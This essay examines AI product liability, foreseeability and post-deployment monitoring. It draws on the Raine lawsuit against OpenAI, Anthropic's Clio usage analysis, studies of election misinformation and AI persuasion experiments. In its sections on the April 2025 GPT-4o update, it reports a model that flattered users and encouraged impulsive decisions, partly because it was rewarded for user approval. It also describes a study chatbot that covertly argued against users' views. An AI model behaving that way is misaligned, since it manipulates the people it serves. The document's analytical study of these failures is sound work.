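Rules that depend on purpose also give companies a reason to describe their products selectively. The 2025 International AI Safety Report notes that companies can redirect general-purpose systems to get around regulations. A supplier could, for example, market a tool as a writing assistant while knowing that police customers use it to assess evidence. The Act's rule on changed purposes would then put duties on the customer, but it would not remove the supplier's incentive. Relins and Birks worry that tailored packaging can make a general model look like a narrow tool, and they want regulators to classify a tool by the model inside it.

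It is easier to show that a company could escape a rule by changing a system's use or description than to show that a company has done so for that reason. OpenAI's position in recent American lawsuits shows how much classification can matter to a company. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would take it outside the stricter standards of product liability law. But that dispute is about how to classify an existing system, and it is not evidence that OpenAI changed what ChatGPT is used for.

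### Foreseeability in court

Those lawsuits also test whether a developer can defend itself by saying it could not foresee a use. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed later that year, sets out the legal standard for a defective design. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits.

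The parents argue that OpenAI could foresee that vulnerable teenagers would become dependent on ChatGPT and turn to it in a crisis. In their complaint, they call the death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of design choices. They cite a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that teenagers use ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach. They also allege that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

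In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Futurism). It also denied that the chatbot caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI added in a public statement that the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025).

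The plea covers several possibilities, and it applies only if the court finds there was a cause to attribute. Defence lawyers often plead this way, so it is weak evidence of what anyone at OpenAI had failed to imagine. Two of its terms are also hard to reconcile. If a company's rules prohibit a use, somebody there has presumably thought of it, so the use is hard to call unforeseeable even though it may breach the rules.

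OpenAI makes a different argument about the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. One person's plan is much harder to foresee than a kind of conversation. Some of ChatGPT's many millions of users will certainly be suicidal teenagers, even if nobody can name them in advance, so the breadth of uses is a poor excuse for failing to prepare for such conversations. The alleged 377 flags in the Raine case also raise the question of what OpenAI's systems had detected about Adam himself, and whether that obliged the company to act.

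The Raine case is now part of a much larger proceeding. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), although National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) puts the number at 12. By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him, and Focal News still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question. If the court decides that it is a service, the parents' strict product liability claims would probably fail. Their negligence claims could continue, and those also depend on what OpenAI could reasonably have foreseen.

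## What observation of systems in use has shown

What a company could have foreseen depends partly on what it could see once people were using its product. *Post-deployment monitoring* is the collection of evidence, after release, on how people use a system and what effects it has. It draws on three kinds of data, which different organisations hold:

- **Integration and usage data** record which products a model is built into and how much traffic each one sends. The developer and the cloud companies that host the model have these. They reveal little about what goes on inside a customer's product, and for a model that anyone can download there may be no records at all.
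- **Application data** record what people ask a particular product and what it answers. The company that runs the product has them, whether that is OpenAI for ChatGPT or a bank for its own chatbot. Nobody can tell from them whether a user followed the advice.
- **Impact and incident data** concern what happened afterwards. Hospitals, courts, journalists and users each have some of these, often without knowing that AI was involved.

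Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pains to rest, and he has a heart attack that night. The chatbot's operator has a record of the advice and the hospital has a record of the heart attack, but nobody has both.

### Studying conversations without reading them

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a developer can't simply have its staff read the logs. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a system called Clio that summarises conversations in bulk. It works roughly as follows, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of its privacy protections:

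1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other personal details.
2. A program groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters that contain few conversations or few users, for example fewer than 50.
4. A language model summarises each remaining cluster, and another check grades the summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

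Clio can find a use that no tester had listed, because nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. But the third step makes rare uses harder to find. If 40 conversations in a sample of a million concern a new and dangerous use, they will disappear or blend into a larger cluster, although the same rate would produce 40,000 such conversations in a billion.

Lowering the threshold would expose more about individuals. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details might get past several stages at once, and that even anonymous totals could reveal something sensitive about a community. *CLIOPATRA* describes how to extract private information from Clio's output.

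Analysts can count rarer uses if they decide in advance what to look for. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Anthropic searched 250,000 conversations from one week for political topics. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.01% of American conversations asked Claude whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% broke the company's rules on elections. Even if every conversation in the sample was American, those shares amount to about 25 and five conversations, respectively. With only five cases, the true rate of rule-breaking could plausibly be a third of the estimate or more than double it.

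### Is most use familiar?

Usage logs give some support to the objection that people mostly use chatbots for a few well-known tasks, so developers can foresee and test most use. If that is right, the breadth of uses matters less than the 2025 report suggests. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and their academic co-authors classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and put nearly 80% of them into three groups: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. Anthropic (2026), in the June edition of its Economic Index, sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. A developer would expect all of these uses.

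Use looks more varied when researchers sort it into finer categories. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in the January edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*, found more than 3,000 different work tasks in their sample. The ten most common accounted for 24% of conversations, and the others averaged about one in 4,000 each. *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, from The Decoder, reported that by February use was "spreading out but getting simpler".

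Broad categories also hide who is using the system and how much is at stake. "Explanation" covers both why the sky is blue and what a biopsy result means. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, argues that earlier research relied on categories that stay stable across hundreds of millions of conversations but are too coarse to show what they contain in any one country. Even a rich English-speaking country can depart from the global pattern. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found substantial use of languages other than English and a growing amount of self-expression.

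A rare use can still involve many people. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A use taken up by only one in a thousand of them would involve half a million people, and a developer that tested uses in order of popularity might never get to it.

The mix of uses also changes with the date. Anthropic found that personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support and medical information. Tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the American filing deadline as on an average day in May. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in October 2026 were about elections or voting, compared with more than 5% on Election Day. A developer that tested a new model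 by replaying October's conversations would therefore have given these topics about a tenth of the weight they had on Election Day.

Anyone could have predicted these surges from a calendar, and Anthropic did expect the one in November. So the objection does show that developers can imagine what people will do with a chatbot, but it gives much less reason to think they can test all of those uses.

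### Emotional advice and the April 2025 update

ChatGPT's use for personal and emotional advice illustrates the difference between what a developer failed to foresee and what it failed to test. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to its model GPT-4o that turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

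The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the model did well on the standard tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' approval. Staff recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

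The A/B test had the realism that laboratory tests lack, since it involved real people with real problems. Its results were still misleading because it measured whether people liked the answers, and sycophantic models are good at producing answers people like. More monitoring of the same kind would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

In August 2024, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o warned that users might come to rely on the model emotionally. OpenAI later wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to an extent it had not seen a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. That explains why the company underestimated the scale, but not much else, because it had already identified the risk of emotional reliance.

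Before the update, researchers had also shown how to study the problem. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an automated analysis of more than three million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. It also summarises a trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days while researchers tracked their loneliness, social lives and dependence on the chatbot. According to OpenAI, its work on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its release process.

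OpenAI had therefore foreseen the hazard and had ways of measuring it, but released the update without measuring it. The only thing it plausibly could not have foreseen was that these particular changes would together cause sycophancy, and a test of the finished model could have detected that even if nobody had predicted it.

Dependence would have been harder to test for than sycophancy, because it builds up slowly, while sycophancy is visible in a single answer. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or about one every ten weeks, so a 28-day trial before each would have been possible but would have seriously delayed them.

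In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Even with the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had that spring, this would be 750,000 people. The estimate does not measure whether the chatbot helped them or made them worse. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and the chat logs contain no comparable group of people who talked to someone else or had no one to talk to.

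### Wrong answers about voting

Some harms persist even when they are well known. By the time the 2025 International AI Safety Report used invented polling places as an example in its discussion of risk assessment, chatbots had already given voters a lot of false information. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 test in which a majority of raters judged about half of the chatbots' answers inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message, which is not allowed anywhere in the United States.

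Two years later, the models were better but still unreliable. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six leading models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. In June 2026 the researchers asked each model about voting in ten states, in English and Spanish. They based the routine questions on advice from current and former election officials and checked the answers against official sources.

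Of the answers to routine questions, 12% in English and 18% in Spanish were outdated or inaccurate. Another 16% of the English answers were correct but omitted something a voter might need, such as a deadline. Meta's newer model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The models did much better with questions that contained a false or misleading claim, such as one about rigged voting machines. No model endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time. A likely reason is that a famous conspiracy theory is the same everywhere and many journalists have refuted it, whereas the rules on postal ballots vary by state and sometimes by county, and change often. Developers can foresee that people will ask about voting and still release a model that gets a particular county's deadline wrong.

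De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent legal changes or controversies, so their error rates are probably higher than the national average. They also asked each question only once. A bigger problem is that they reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards of the public apps. A model may therefore have made mistakes in the test that a voter using the app would not have seen. They tested the sixth model, Muse Spark, through Meta's public chatbot, and it had the lowest share of accurate and complete answers in English. Missing safeguards are thus unlikely to account for all the errors, although we can't tell from one model how much they matter for the others.

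Multiplying the error rate by the number of election conversations would not give the number of people misled, because most of those conversations were not about deadlines or polling places, and some users will have checked the answer elsewhere. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in obscure contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures, than in prominent ones. Voters also have the fewest other sources for checking Claude's answers in those obscure contests.

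### Effects on society

AI Democracy Projects (2024), which ran the 2024 test, suggested that hundreds of small errors might frustrate people until they gave up on voting. This is a typical *diffuse effect*, in which each wrong answer does little and any harm comes from many of them together.

To find out whether chatbots changed turnout, researchers would have to separate their influence from that of the candidates, changes in the law, the weather and everything else that differs between elections. Comparing chatbot users with other people would not be enough, because the two groups probably differed in age and education to begin with. Once nearly everyone has access to a chatbot, it is hard to find a comparison group at all. If the effect is slow, developers may have replaced the model several times before anyone notices it.

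Incident databases can show that a certain kind of failure occurs, but not how often. The best known, the AI Incident Database, is a public catalogue of harms and near misses drawn largely from news reports. It is valuable to developers planning tests, but the number of entries depends on what journalists notice and what people report, and nobody can turn that number into a rate without knowing how often people used a system safely. Some harms go unreported because the people affected don't connect them to AI. A voter who misses a deadline because of a chatbot, for example, may blame the post office or herself. The database also records harms as events with a date and a victim, so it misses gradual changes, such as a shift in how a country forms its opinions.

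Legal duties to monitor AI systems have a similar limitation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime and to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, but providers also have to know what to look for. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

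The 2025 report goes further and states that no laboratory study before release can capture diffuse effects. Persuasion is a good test of that claim, because one-off experiments have produced alarming results. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with championship debaters, professional canvassers and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the human experts had researched the topic in advance and stood to win £1,000. But participants in such experiments have agreed to a conversation meant to change their minds, which is not why most people use a chatbot.

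Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions much closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

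Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage mainly to the amount of information it can produce quickly, which may help explain the difference. A chatbot that has to wait for the subject to arise, and then argue without being noticed, has little chance to use that advantage. Such opportunities are also limited in everyday life, so their low number is not a flaw in the experiment.

Random assignment gave the study a comparison group, which observers of a whole society lack. The study used a modified chatbot and some volunteers and did not require a public release, so a developer could run the same kind of trial on a new model before launching it. At least some slow effects on individuals can therefore be studied in advance.

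The small result is less precise than the large one. On the experiment's finer scale, covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's views vary. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would typically produce differences of around 0.04 between two of them, before adjusting for people's earlier views. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect on this issue, but it can't easily distinguish a very small effect from none.

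A very small persuasive effect could still matter. One percentage point among 50 million voters is 500,000 people, enough to decide a close referendum if a widely used chatbot pushed them all the same way. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. A lack of evidence counts against large effects, because campaigns would presumably have exploited them by now, but it is only weak evidence against a one-point shift, which pollsters would struggle to detect and could hardly trace to a chatbot.

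The trial also couldn't measure how wider use of the chatbot would change the way people influence one another, because the chatbot had not influenced the friends, newspapers and politicians around its participants. If millions of people used the same chatbot, they might repeat its arguments to one another, and politicians might adjust their positions. Opponents might also notice the slant and campaign against it. Those reactions could make the effect larger or smaller than the one the trial measured.
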